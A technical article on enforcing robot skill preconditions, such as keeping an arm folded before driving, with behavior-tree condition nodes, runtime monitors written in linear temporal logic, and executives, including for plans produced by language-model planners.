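# Behavior Trees and Runtime Monitors as Enforcers of Robot Skill Preconditions

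## Robot skills, their preconditions and the planners that call them

A robot skill is a named capability, such as driving to a place or opening a gripper, that other software can call. Most skills are safe to start only in certain situations. For example, a robot should not drive off with its arm stretched out or open its gripper while holding a glass over a hard floor. Behavior trees, runtime monitors and executives are three kinds of software that can check the situation first and block the skill if it would be unsafe. Behavior trees came to robotics from the videogame industry, where developers used them to control non-player characters. None of the three needs a language model, but they are now also used to check the skills that language models choose, because a rule in a model's instructions works only as far as the model follows it.

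### Skills and skill libraries

*Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026) defines a skill as a programmed action that a robot can execute, typically a software component. Several coordinated skills make up a task, and a coordinated sequence of tasks makes up a mission. *SkiROS2* (Mayr, Rovida and Krueger, 2023) defines a skill more abstractly, as a procedure with parameters that changes the world from some initial state to some new one. This definition is deliberately loose, so that it covers both a neural network that locates objects and a low-level motor routine. The caller needs only the skill's name and some parameters. For example, a program can call `navigate(kitchen)` without specifying which wheels turn.

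A skill library lists the skills a robot offers, with a declaration for each. In *HoloAgent-0* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a declaration contains a command name, typed parameters, preconditions, references to targets and expected effects. The skills are called with commands such as `move_to(room=kitchen)` and `pick(object=mug)`. While a skill runs, it publishes status messages about its progress, and if it fails, the messages include how it failed and whether the robot can recover. The calling software stays the same even though a learned policy may carry out the skill on one robot and a classical controller on another.

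### Preconditions on a robot with an arm

Some wheeled robots must have their arms folded before they drive. In *Simulation Setup Tutorial 3*, a ROS tutorial on moving a two-armed robot, the user has to tuck both arms before sending the robot anywhere, because arms that stick out beyond its footprint (the outline it occupies on the floor) are likely to hit walls. Some robots come with a command for this. Hello Robot's *Homing and Stowing*, part of the manual for its Stretch 4 robot, describes a stow routine that brings the arm and its tool inside the base's footprint.

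Nav2, the standard navigation package for ROS 2, does not check whether a robot's arm is in a safe position for driving, as Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) point out in *ROSMonitoring in Action*. For a simulated Husky base with a Kinova arm, they therefore add a rule outside Nav2 that allows navigation to start only when the arm is in one of two poses, STOWED (folded close to the robot) or CARRY (still compact, but with the gripper and its load out of the laser scanner's way).

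Before a program can check that the arm is folded, someone has to turn the phrase into a predicate, a true-or-false statement about the robot or its surroundings that software can compute from sensor data or stored state. On Stretch 4 the stow pose for the tablet tool comes down to five numbers: arm 0.0, lift 0.3, wrist pitch 0.784, wrist roll 0.0 and wrist yaw 3.633. A natural predicate compares the measured position q of each joint with its stored value s:

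`arm_folded` is true exactly when |qᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every joint i.

The engineer picks the tolerance ε. If it is too tight, the robot will not drive when the arm has sagged a little, and if it is too loose, the predicate is still true when an elbow sticks out. The stored values are also specific to one tool, so a predicate written for the tablet may be wrong once someone mounts a gripper.

A precondition is a fact that must hold before a skill may start. For `navigate(place)`, it is `arm_folded`. A guard is a condition that software rechecks while the skill runs, stopping the skill if the condition fails. The same predicate can usefully serve as both. If the arm swings out during the drive, the `arm_folded` precondition has already passed, and only a guard will stop the wheels. A postcondition is a fact that should hold once the skill has succeeded. For `navigate(place)`, it is that the robot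 is at the place.

Postconditions let a planner put skills in order. As *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) explains, the planner searches for a sequence in which each skill's postconditions fulfil the preconditions of the next. For example, `fold_arm` should leave `arm_folded` true, as `navigate` requires. But in the ROS tutorial the robot sometimes gets stuck while tucking its arms, and the user has to give the command again. If a program had set `arm_folded` to true when it sent the command, instead of reading the joints, the value would be wrong.

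The vocabulary differs between systems. Mayr and colleagues call guards "hold-conditions". In their platform, a skill counts as failed if its postconditions do not hold at the end, even if its code ran without error. *SkiNet, A Petri Net Generation Tool* (2022) calls guards invariants, and a skill's invariants can differ from its preconditions. Its example skill `go_to` starts only if the robot can move and has power, and keeps running only while `is_auto` and `is_powered` hold. In *MoMaStage* (2026), which treats a two-armed mobile robot, a precondition is a predicate over the region the robot is in and what each gripper holds.

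Systems also differ in where they check preconditions. In *PROSKILL* (2024), a language for writing skills, the check is part of the skill. A drone's `takeoff` has four preconditions, including that the drone is on the ground, and if any of them fails, the call returns and the drone gets no command. The navigation skill would be the tidiest place for the folded-arm rule too, but Nav2's developers could not know which arm, if any, a given robot would carry, so the rule has to go somewhere else.

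### Topics, services and actions

Most of the systems relevant here run on ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System. A robot's software in ROS 2 consists of separate programs, called nodes, that exchange messages. ROS 2's *Interfaces (topics, services, actions)* distinguishes three ways to exchange them. A topic is a one-way stream, for example of sensor readings, and several nodes can publish to it while several others listen. A service is a request with a reply, for short jobs. An action is for long jobs such as driving across a building. A client sends a goal, and the server accepts or rejects it, sends feedback while it works, and returns a result at the end. The client can cancel the goal before it finishes, and the server can abort it, as the turtle simulator in ROS 2's *Understanding actions* does when a second goal arrives before the turtle has finished the first.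 An action consists of three services and two topics, and a unique identifier for each goal links their messages. Dispatching `navigate(kitchen)` means handing the call to the software that moves the robot, which on a ROS 2 robot is usually done by sending an action goal to Nav2.

### Planner, executive and controllers

Since about 1990, many robots have divided control among three layers of software. Kortenkamp and Simmons, in *Robotic Systems Architectures and Programming*, illustrate the layers with a robot that delivers mail in an office building. The planner chooses the order of the deliveries. The executive breaks each delivery into steps (follow this corridor, pass through that door, look for the office number), starts each step at the right time, monitors it and handles whatever goes wrong. The controllers connect sensors to motors in fast loops and keep the robot from bumping into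 things.

*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) justifies the division into layers by what each layer has to store. Controllers work from current sensor readings and keep as little memory as possible. The middle layer, the sequencer, stores information about the past. The planner makes predictions, which can become outdated or prove wrong. The world may change before the plan is ready, or a step may turn out differently than predicted, leaving the remaining steps to run in a situation they do not fit. Gat calls the symptom "running researcher syndrome", after the person who has to chase the robot to reach its emergency stop button.

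Preconditions need checking during execution, however good the planner is. A good plan may fold the arm at step two and drive at step five, but driving is still dangerous if a person pulls the arm out at step four. The system has to check the arm again just before driving. Kortenkamp and Simmons ask for something similar even in the lowest layer. A routine that grasps door knobs is not responsible for bringing the robot within reach of one, but it should recognize when the knob is out of reach and signal the problem.

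### Classical planners and language-model planners

A classical planner is a search algorithm that works on a formal description of the world, typically in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The description names the predicates and gives each action its preconditions and effects. For the robot with the arm, driving would look something like this:

```
(:action navigate
  :parameters (?from ?to - place)
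  :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (arm-folded))
  :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (not (robot-at ?from))))
```

The planner can use `navigate` only at a point in the plan where `(arm-folded)` is true. If the arm starts out unfolded, the planner has to put a folding action first, and it finds no plan if the description contains no such action. This guarantee covers only what the description states. Without `(arm-folded)` in the precondition, every plan would still be formally valid, but a robot that navigated with its arm unfolded would hit the door frame.

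A language-model planner takes in text and returns text. In *OpenGo* (2026), a robot dog's planner receives the task, a person's instructions, a description of the scene and the skill library, and returns an ordered list of skills with their parameters. The model sends no motor commands. The multi-robot planner in *Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) returns a similar list, in which each entry names a phase of the mission, a robot and one of that robot's skills. Such planners are attractive because a person can make a request in ordinary words, without an engineer first writing it as a formal goal.

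The best language models can now solve many planning tasks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated PDDL tasks, 45 from each of eight domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best classical planner tested. GPT-3.5, a few years older, solved none. The newer models still lack soundness, the property that every plan a planner returns is valid. When a language model fails on a task, it may return a plan with an illegal step, whereas a classical planner returns no plan. Corrêa and colleagues therefore ran a separate validation program on all the models' plans to find the valid ones.

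The first problem for a robot is a plan that includes actions it has no skill for. Liu and colleagues note that older executives could assume that every action in a plan came from a fixed list. `pick(red_cup)` might fail, but it named something the robot could do. A language model can write "Carefully organize the workspace", which corresponds to no skill. A program can easily catch this error by looking the name up in the skill library.

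A call to `navigate(kitchen)` with the arm extended is harder to catch. The skill and the kitchen both exist, so looking up names will never reveal the error. The call is wrong only because of the arm's position at that moment. Describing the robot's state in the prompt helps, but the description can go out of date, and some facts do not exist yet when the model plans. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a rover's destination becomes known only after a drone has finished its search.

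### Four places for one rule

In systems of this kind the planner rarely acts on the robot directly, as the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) observes. Several programs stand between the model's text and the wheels. An engineer can write "arm folded before driving" into the prompt or into one of those programs:

- In the prompt, the rule is a sentence of text; the language model evaluates it while composing its answer, and the same model can ignore it.
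- In a behavior tree, a structure of nodes that a program runs through again and again to decide which skill runs, the rule is a condition node in front of `navigate`; the program that runs the tree evaluates it, and anyone who writes a tree without the node can ignore it, including a language model, as can any program that sends goals to Nav2 directly.
- In a runtime monitor, which reads messages on their way to Nav2, the rule is a formal property; the monitor evaluates it for each navigation goal that passes through, and any node whose messages take another path can ignore it.
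- In an executive, the component that receives requested skills and alone decides whether to start them, the rule is a check just before dispatch; the executive evaluates it, and the planner cannot ignore it, though software with its own connection to the motors can.

A rule in the prompt works only if the model follows it, and Liu and colleagues found that their planner kept proposing invalid steps even when given the skills and constraints. A rule enforced elsewhere does not depend on the model's compliance. *Towards Agentic Robots* cites a system, ROSClaw, that checks every call to a physical robot against speed limits and a list of permitted interfaces, and blocks any invalid call the model produces.

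The check works only if every command goes through it, and ROS 2 makes it easy to build a robot on which some commands do not. Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor covers only the traffic of the nodes listed in its configuration. The turtle simulator accepts rotation goals through an action, but it also accepts velocity commands on a topic, which a check on the action would miss. The two-armed robot in the ROS tutorial has on-screen arrows for driving the base by hand. They let an operator bring the robot closer to a table than the navigation software would allow, and they work without obstacle avoidance. A folded-arm rule that applies to navigation goals would not block these manual commands either.

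## Preconditions as condition nodes in a behavior tree

A behavior tree that checks `arm_folded` before running `navigate` applies the folded-arm rule to every drive that goes through the tree, whichever planner requested it. But two trees with the same condition before the same skill can behave differently during the drive, because one may check the arm throughout and the other only once, before the drive starts.

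### Ticks and return values

A program runs the tree by sending a signal, called a tick, from the root, for example ten times a second. Control nodes pass the tick to some of their children until it reaches the leaves. As Filippone and colleagues explain, a node that receives a tick does its work and immediately returns success, failure or running to its parent. If driving the robot to the kitchen takes a minute, the leaf for that action starts the drive on the first tick and returns running, then checks on each later tick whether the drive has ended.

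Leaves are either action nodes or condition nodes. An action node starts a skill or keeps it going. A condition node evaluates a predicate without moving the robot. It returns success if the predicate is true and failure if it is false, and it never returns running.

The Nav2 documentation warns newcomers not to confuse behavior tree nodes with ROS 2 nodes. A behavior tree node is part of one program, whereas a ROS 2 node is a whole program. Similarly, an action node in a behavior tree often sends its job to a ROS 2 action server but does not have to.

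The two most important control nodes are the sequence and the fallback. A sequence ticks its children from left to right until one returns failure or running, then returns that same value. If all of them succeed, it returns success. A fallback ticks its children in the same order but stops when one returns success or running, and it returns failure if they all fail. Filippone and colleagues use both in a tree for picking up a ball. A fallback first checks whether the ball is close, and sends the robot toward it only if it is not. This fallback is part of a sequence, so the robot grasps only after the fallback has succeeded.

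A condition's effect therefore depends on its parent. A false condition at the front of a sequence blocks everything to its right, while a true condition at the front of a fallback makes everything to its right unnecessary. A third type of control node, the decorator, has a single child and changes how that child behaves. The Inverter, for instance, swaps success and failure.

### The folded-arm rule, tick by tick

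The simplest tree for the rule has a condition and an action under a sequence:

```
Sequence
├── ArmFolded
└── Navigate(kitchen)
```

Suppose the program ticks this tree every 100 ms and the sequence starts from its first child each time. Four seconds into the drive, someone pulls the arm out.

| Tick | `ArmFolded` | `Navigate(kitchen)` | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | sends a goal to Nav2, returns running | running |
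| 2 to 40 | success | running | running |
| 41 | failure | gets no tick; the sequence halts it | failure |

On tick 41 the sequence stops at the condition and doesn't tick `Navigate`. Nav2 already has its goal and would keep driving the robot, so the sequence also halts `Navigate` by calling a function that should cancel the goal. Over the first 40 ticks, the condition served first as a precondition and then as a guard, with no extra code for either.

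This robot stops and then stands in the corridor with its arm out. To make it recover, the engineer can put the condition in a fallback next to a skill that makes it true:

```
Sequence
├── Fallback
│   ├── ArmFolded
│   └── FoldArm
└── Navigate(kitchen)
```

As long as the arm is folded, the fallback succeeds at its first child and does not tick `FoldArm`. On tick 41 `ArmFolded` fails, so the fallback starts `FoldArm`, which returns running. The fallback and the sequence then also return running, and the sequence has to stop the drive. In BehaviorTree.CPP, the C++ library that Nav2 uses for its trees, this kind of sequence halts every child to the right of the running one. If folding takes two seconds, `ArmFolded` succeeds again around tick 61, and `Navigate` sends Nav2 a new goal. The root returns running the whole time, so the tree's caller does not have to handle the interruption.

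This tree can still start `Navigate` with the arm unfolded. If the arm gets stuck, as it sometimes does in the ROS tutorial, but `FoldArm` returns success anyway, the fallback succeeds without rechecking the joints, and `Navigate` starts within the same tick. On the next tick, `ArmFolded` fails and the tree halts the drive again, so the robot jerks forward for a tenth of a second at a time. A second `ArmFolded` between the fallback and `Navigate` prevents this, because the drive then starts only if the joints are in the folded position.

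### Reactive sequences and sequences with memory

Both traces assume a reactive sequence, which starts again at its first child on every tick. A sequence with memory instead resumes at the child that was running on the previous tick.

Memory is useful for the steps of a mission. In a reactive sequence of "pick up the cup, drive to the kitchen, put the cup down", the robot would be told to pick up the cup again on every tick of the drive. A sequence with memory skips steps that have already succeeded. This makes it unsuitable for a guard, which must be rechecked while the action runs. In the first tree above, a sequence with memory would tick `ArmFolded` on tick 1, find the arm folded, and go straight to `Navigate` from tick 2 onward. It would still do so on tick 41, and the robot would keep driving with its arm out. If the robot reached the kitchen, the sequence would return success. bteng's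 *Guard Condition*, a page from the documentation of a small behavior-tree library, describes the same failure for a condition that checks whether the path is clear.

The mistake is easy to make because "sequence" has two meanings. In the standard textbook on behavior trees, by Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren, a plain "sequence" is reactive, but in BehaviorTree.CPP a plain `Sequence` has memory, so once a child returns running, it does not tick the earlier children again (Faconti, *sequence_node.h File Reference*, 2025).

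| Behavior | Colledanchise and Ögren | BehaviorTree.CPP |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from the first child on every tick | Sequence | `ReactiveSequence` |
| Resumes at the running child | Sequence with memory | `Sequence` |
| Resumes at the running child, and after a failure at the failed child | no equivalent | `SequenceWithMemory` |

If an engineer copies a tree from the textbook into an XML file for the library and keeps the node names, every guard in it becomes a check made only at the start. `SequenceWithMemory`, in the last row, is worse for preconditions. If `Navigate` fails because a chair blocks the way and a node higher in the tree retries the sequence, `SequenceWithMemory` resumes at `Navigate`, so the second drive starts without a check of the arm.

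The usual arrangement is to nest the two. The steps of the mission go under a sequence with memory, and each step is a small reactive sequence holding one skill and its conditions:

```
Sequence                      (with memory)
├── ReactiveSequence
│   ├── ArmFolded
│   └── Navigate(kitchen)
└── ReactiveSequence
    ├── GripperOverTable
    └── OpenGripper
```

If the arm unfolds on the way, the first reactive sequence fails, so the outer sequence fails as well and the gripper stays shut.

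### Growing a tree backwards from a goal

Writing such trees by hand gets tedious once skills have many preconditions and each of those needs a skill of its own to restore it. Colledanchise and Ögren describe a regular pattern for this, the postcondition-precondition-action pattern. It takes a fact that should hold, a skill that can bring it about, and the preconditions of that skill, and arranges them like this:

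```
Fallback
├── postcondition
└── Sequence
    ├── precondition 1
    ├── precondition 2
    └── action
```

If the postcondition already holds, the fallback succeeds and the robot does nothing. Otherwise, the sequence checks the preconditions and runs the action if they are all true. Filippone and colleagues' ball tree nearly follows this pattern, because it checks whether the ball is near before approaching it, but it does not start by checking whether the robot is already holding the ball.

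Every precondition in the pattern is itself a fact that should hold, so an engineer can replace it with another copy of the pattern. This is how a tree grows backwards from a goal. Take the goal that the robot is in the kitchen. `navigate` achieves it and needs the arm folded. `fold_arm` achieves that, and say that it needs some free space around the arm:

```
Fallback
├── RobotAt(kitchen)
└── Sequence
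    ├── Fallback
    │   ├── ArmFolded
    │   └── Sequence
    │       ├── SpaceAroundArm
    │       └── FoldArm
    └── Navigate(kitchen)
```

The robot has no skill for making space, so `SpaceAroundArm` stays a bare condition. If the arm is out and a shelf is in the way, the tree returns failure and the robot stays where it is.

PA-BT, an algorithm by Colledanchise, Diogo Almeida and Ögren whose name is short for planning and acting using behavior trees, grows the tree automatically while the robot works. It starts with a tree that contains only the goal conditions, and it has a list of skills with their preconditions and postconditions, much like the actions in a PDDL file. Then it repeats a short loop:

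1. Tick the tree until it returns failure.
2. Find the condition that caused the failure.
3. Look up the skills that have this condition among their postconditions.
4. Replace the condition with a fallback that contains the condition itself and, for each of these skills, a sequence of its preconditions followed by the skill.
5. If the new part of the tree would undo something that another part needs, move it further to the left, so that it runs first.

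The last step prevents the robot from going back and forth. Suppose the goal is to have the robot at its charging dock and a glass on the kitchen table, with the dock condition on the left. When the robot leaves the dock to deliver the glass, the dock condition fails on the next tick, so the robot returns to the dock and then sets out for the kitchen again. With the glass condition on the left, the robot delivers the glass before returning to the dock.

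PA-BT expands a condition only when it fails, so the tree contains only what has been needed so far. If a robot's arm has always been folded, its tree has no `FoldArm` action. The first time the arm is not folded, the tree fails once and PA-BT adds `FoldArm`.

The algorithm always puts a skill's preconditions before the skill, and the reactive sequences turn these conditions into guards, so nobody can forget the folded-arm rule at one of the twenty places where the robot drives. As with a PDDL description, this works only if the entry for `navigate` includes the folded-arm condition.

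Trees of this shape do not fit easily into BehaviorTree.CPP's reactive nodes. The library's *BT::ReactiveSequence Class Reference* tells users to put at most one asynchronous child, one that can return running, in such a sequence. The tree above has two, `Navigate` and the fallback that contains `FoldArm`, although they never run at the same moment. The page describes an exception that can be thrown in this case, but the flag that enables it is off by default. The notes for version 4.6 in BehaviorTree.CPP's *Releases* call the reactive nodes "unfortunately hard to use correctly" and report a long discussion with no easy answer. The same version added a test for trees grown backwards, according to BehaviorTree.CPP's *Changelog for package behaviortree_cpp* (2025), so the maintainers intend to support them.

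### Precondition attributes in BehaviorTree.CPP

BehaviorTree.CPP also lets an engineer attach a condition to any node as an attribute in the XML file, without a separate condition node. The attribute holds a short script that reads the blackboard, a store of named values that the nodes of a tree share. These attributes make use of a fourth return value, skipped, which means that the node did not run and its parent should pass over it. In the library's source code from April 2025, BehaviorTree.CPP's *tree_node.cpp*, four attributes can decide a node's result before the node's own code gets the tick:

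| Attribute | When the library evaluates it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `_failureIf` | before the node starts | if true, the node returns failure without running |
| `_successIf` | before the node starts | if true, the node returns success without running |
| `_skipIf` | before the node starts | if true, the node returns skipped without running |
| `_while` | before the node starts and on every tick while it runs | if false, the node returns skipped; if it was running, the library halts it first |

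Only `_while` can act as a guard, and only `_failureIf` returns failure. No single attribute does both, which is what the folded-arm rule needs.

The difference between skipped and failure matters because of what the parent does next. A `Sequence` that gets failure from a child stops and returns failure. One that gets skipped moves on to the next child within the same tick, as the loop in BehaviorTree.CPP's *sequence_node.cpp* shows. It returns skipped itself only if all of its children did, and otherwise success. Consider a robot that carries a glass to the kitchen and puts it down there:

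```xml
<Sequence>
  <Navigate goal="kitchen" _while="arm_folded"/>
  <OpenGripper/>
</Sequence>
```

If the arm comes loose in the corridor, `_while` turns false, the library halts `Navigate` and the robot brakes, as the engineer intended. The sequence then runs `OpenGripper`, the glass falls on the floor, and the sequence returns success. If the arm was out from the beginning, the robot drops the glass without driving anywhere.

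Replacing `_while` with `_failureIf="!arm_folded"` would prevent the drive from starting with the arm out and keep the gripper shut, but it would not stop a drive already under way. The nested tree with two reactive sequences handles both cases. Another fix is to keep `_while` and put a condition node `RobotAt(kitchen)` before `OpenGripper`. If the drive is skipped, the robot is not in the kitchen, so this condition fails and the sequence stops.

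`_while` also depends on something updating the blackboard. Suppose a leaf called `ReadArm` reads the joints and writes `arm_folded`, and it comes before `Navigate` in a plain `Sequence`. The sequence has memory, so it doesn't tick `ReadArm` during the drive. The library evaluates `_while` ten times a second but gets the same old value each time. Either `ReadArm` has to be in a reactive sequence, or a separate process has to keep writing the value. Since version 4.6, the blackboard has stored a timestamp with each entry, so a node can check whether a value is too old to trust.

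Experienced users can misjudge when the attributes apply. *Precondition not checked in ReactiveSequence*, an issue report mrjogo filed in January 2025, describes a node that never finishes on its own and has `_successIf="my_var != 0"` attached. The node follows a script in a `ReactiveSequence`, and the script sets `my_var` to 42 on the third tick. mrjogo expected the node to succeed at that point, but the log shows it running indefinitely. A reactive sequence ticks all its children again, but the library doesn't check start-only attributes on a child that is already running. The maintainers responded in version 4.9.0 by adding comments that explain when the library evaluates each attribute.

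mrjogo got around the problem with a decorator called `Precondition`, which takes a condition and a child. In BehaviorTree.CPP's *script_precondition.h*, as it stood in mid-April 2025, the decorator evaluated its condition on every tick and by default returned failure when the condition was false. That is nearly what the folded-arm rule asks for. (The branch for a false condition contained no call to halt the child, so an engineer had to make sure that something else would stop the wheels.) Version 4.7.0, released later that month, changed the decorator so that it checks its condition once and then lets the child run to completion. A tree that used it as a guard got a start-only check with the upgrade, although its XML file had not changed by a single character. The release notes do list this as a behavioral change.

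Version 4.11.0, from 8 November 2026, added two more attributes, `_onlyIf` and `_onStart`. In an early draft of the code, BehaviorTree.CPP evaluated `_onlyIf` when the node was about to start and skipped the node if the condition was false. That would make `_onlyIf` another start-only check, with the same problem that the next child runs after the skip. In a separate draft, `_onStart` ran a script before the node began but did not affect whether the node ran, so it is suited to setting values, not to enforcing a precondition.

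More worryingly, older versions silently stored both attributes under their new names and ignored them, according to Faconti in *behaviortree_cpp*. If a tree has `_onlyIf="arm_folded"` on its `Navigate` node, a robot with version 4.10 loads it without an error and then drives even when the arm is not folded. An engineer can catch both this problem and the changed decorator by testing the library version installed on the robot, making `arm_folded` false once before a drive and once during one.

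### Conditions in Nav2 and Flowstate

Nav2's built-in condition nodes check things such as whether the goal has changed, whether the robot has reached it, whether the robot has received an initial position, and whether the battery is low. None of them concerns an arm, but an engineer can write a new condition node and add it to the behavior tree that Nav2 runs internally. The new check then applies to navigation goals from any program, including those that bypass the robot's mission tree, unless a goal specifies a different tree for Nav2 to use.

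An engineer who reuses one of the existing conditions has to check whether success means that the skill may run or that it may not. `isBatteryLow` returns success when the battery is low, so as a precondition for driving it needs an Inverter as its parent. According to Nav2's documentation, engineers typically pair condition nodes with a reactive fallback. If `isBatteryLow`, without the Inverter, and `Navigate` are children of a reactive fallback, a low battery interrupts the drive, but the fallback then returns success, and a sequence above it would continue as if the robot had arrived.

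Nav2 also has a control node, `PipelineSequence`, which is halfway between the two kinds of sequence. It moves forward through its children, but on every tick it also re-ticks all the children before the current one. If any of them fails, it halts them all and returns failure. `ArmFolded` works as a guard at the front of such a sequence. Unlike a reactive sequence, `PipelineSequence` is designed to have several long-running children at once, so that Nav2 can compute new paths while it follows an old one. In Nav2's code, it treats skipped children much as BehaviorTree.CPP's own sequence does, returning skipped if all the children were skipped and success otherwise.

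Flowstate, Intrinsic's platform for industrial robots, makes a different choice. According to Intrinsic's *Behavior trees*, any node can carry a condition, which the software evaluates once, when the node is next in line. The node starts running if the condition is true and fails if it is false. A sequence in Flowstate fails as soon as one of its children fails, so a drive that is blocked by its condition also keeps the gripper from opening. This is the safer default for a precondition, but the condition cannot act as a guard because Flowstate does not evaluate it again once the node is running. An engineer could split a long drive into shorter legs and attach the condition to each, which would limit how far the robot travels with its arm out to about one leg.

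Flowstate's conditions can read values from a blackboard or run a subtree and use its result. A subtree is better for checking whether an arm is folded because it can call a skill that measures the arm when the condition is evaluated. A blackboard entry about the arm comes from the last time a skill reported it, so it may be several minutes old. Conditions can also be combined in lists, and an empty `all_of` list evaluates to true. If a program assembles the list of preconditions and a bug leaves it empty, every skill is allowed to start.

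### How far the robot travels before it stops

Even when the guard works perfectly, the robot keeps moving for a while after the arm comes out. An engineer can estimate the stopping distance from the speed v, the braking deceleration a, and three delays.

The first delay, t_sense, runs from the moment the predicate becomes false in reality until the value that the condition node reads is also false. The second is the wait for the next tick, which lasts up to a full period T_tick if the new value arrives just after the tree has checked the condition. The third, t_halt, runs from the failed condition to the start of braking and includes the halt function, the request to cancel the goal, and the controller's response. The robot keeps its full speed v during these delays, so in the worst case it travels v(t_sense + T_tick + t_halt) before it starts to brake.

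Then it brakes. A robot that slows down at a constant rate a needs v/a seconds to stop, and its average speed in that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a). Together:

d = v(t_sense + T_tick + t_halt) + v²/(2a)

For a robot that drives at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², with t_sense = 50 ms, T_tick = 100 ms and t_halt = 20 ms:

d = 1 × (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02) + 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.17 m + 0.25 m = 0.42 m

The robot travels up to 42 cm with its arm out. Ticking the tree twice as often shortens this by only 5 cm. Halving the speed reduces it to about 15 cm, because braking distance shrinks with the square of the speed. At 2 m/s the robot travels 1.34 m, which is more than the width of many corridors.

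The formula also works in the other direction. If τ is the sum of the three delays and D is the free space that the robot can count on, the highest speed at which it still stops in time is

v = a(√(τ² + 2D/a) − τ)

With the same delays and brakes and 20 cm of free space, this gives about 0.62 m/s.

These figures depend on the assumed delays. All leaves of a tree normally share one thread, so a leaf that waits for a slow camera before returning its value delays the tick for every other node. If it blocks for one second, T_tick is one second and the distance grows from 42 cm to 1.32 m. The tolerance ε in the predicate also matters, because the delay is measured from the moment `arm_folded` becomes false, and with a loose tolerance the elbow is already some way out by then.

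The halt function is worth testing separately, because BehaviorTree.CPP calls it but the developer of each action node writes it. In mrjogo's example it is empty, which is harmless for a node that only returns running. If the halt function of `Navigate` were empty, the tree would mark the node as halted on tick 41 while Nav2 kept driving the robot to the kitchen.

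## Runtime monitors that check and block ROS messages

A behavior tree checks the arm only before drives it starts itself. If an operator's program sends its own goal to Nav2, the mission tree never ticks `ArmFolded` for that drive. A runtime monitor reads the messages between programs while the robot runs and checks them against a property written in a formal language. If an engineer places the monitor in the path of the messages, it can also block those that violate the property, without changes to Nav2 or the program that sent the goal.

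The research field behind these monitors is runtime verification. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) contrasts it with model checking, which examines every execution that a complete model of a system allows. A monitor examines only the current execution. It needs no model, so it also works for software whose internals can't be inspected, but it gives no information about executions that have not happened.

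### Writing a rule in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a common language for such properties. Its formulas describe a trace, which is a sequence of positions, one for each event. At each position some predicates are true and the others false. Besides the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), LTL has operators for time:

| Formula | True at position i when |
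|---|---|
| `X φ` ("next") | φ is true at position i + 1 |
| `F φ` ("eventually") | φ is true at some position k ≥ i |
| `G φ` ("always") | φ is true at every position k ≥ i |
| `φ U ψ` ("until") | ψ is true at some position k ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i up to k − 1 |

In LTL, the folded-arm rule is

`G (nav_request → arm_folded)`

where `nav_request` is true only at the event in which some program asks for a drive. At all other positions the implication is true, whatever the arm is doing. The formula therefore states a precondition. If someone pulls the arm out in the middle of the drive, there is no new request at that moment and the formula stays true. A guard needs a predicate that is true during the whole drive, as in `G (navigating → arm_folded)`.

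### Satisfied, violated or undecided

LTL formulas are about infinite traces, but a monitor has only the events so far. Bauer and colleagues therefore give the monitor three verdicts. The verdict is "satisfied" if every infinite continuation of the trace so far makes the formula true, "violated" if no continuation does, and "undecided" otherwise.

An "always" property can be refuted but never confirmed. One drive request with the arm out permanently violates the folded-arm rule, but even a thousand correct requests do not satisfy it, because the next one may be wrong. The reverse holds for "eventually" properties. `F at_dock` is satisfied as soon as the robot reaches its charging dock. Until then the verdict is undecided, even after three hours of wandering, because the robot might dock in the next minute.

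An "until" property can become either permanently satisfied or permanently violated. Bauer and colleagues use one for a C++ program that must not spawn a thread before it has finished initializing. A formula of the same form, `¬nav_request U initial_pose`, states that a robot must not drive before it has received its initial position. This property is satisfied if the position arrives first and violated if a drive request does.

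| Property | Can a monitor report "satisfied"? | Can it report "violated"? |
|---|---|---|
| `G (nav_request → arm_folded)` | no | yes |
| `F at_dock` | yes | no |
| `¬nav_request U initial_pose` | yes | yes |
| `G F at_dock` (the robot docks again and again, forever) | no | no |

Properties like the last one are common but useless for monitoring. Bauer and colleagues took 97 LTL formulas from a well-known collection of software specifications and found that a monitor could only ever return "undecided" for 43 of them. To catch a robot that fails to dock, an engineer has to add a deadline, such as "the robot docks within ten minutes", so that a finite trace can refute the property.

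Turning a formula φ into a monitor is automatic. Bauer and colleagues' procedure uses automata, which are sets of states with transitions between them, so that each event moves the automaton from one state to another:

1. Build one automaton that accepts exactly the infinite traces satisfying φ, and a second one for ¬φ.
2. In each automaton, mark the states from which an accepted trace is still possible.
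3. Make both automata deterministic, so that every event leads to exactly one next state.
4. Run the two side by side. If the automaton for φ has left its marked states, output "violated". If the automaton for ¬φ has left its marked states, output "satisfied". Otherwise output "undecided".
5. Merge states that behave identically.

For the folded-arm rule, this gives a machine with two states. It starts in "undecided" and stays there until a drive request arrives with the arm out, which moves it to "violated". In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but this rarely matters in practice. For the 54 formulas in the collection that could produce a verdict, the monitors had about as many states as the formulas had symbols.

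Once such a machine reaches "violated", it stays there. This suits a monitor that only reports violations, but causes problems for one that blocks requests. If the monitor rejects an unsafe drive request, the drive never starts, and a later request with the arm folded is safe, but the machine would still output "violated" for it. A blocking monitor therefore has to leave rejected requests out of the trace, or check only the part of the formula inside the `G` afresh for each request.

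### A margin instead of a verdict

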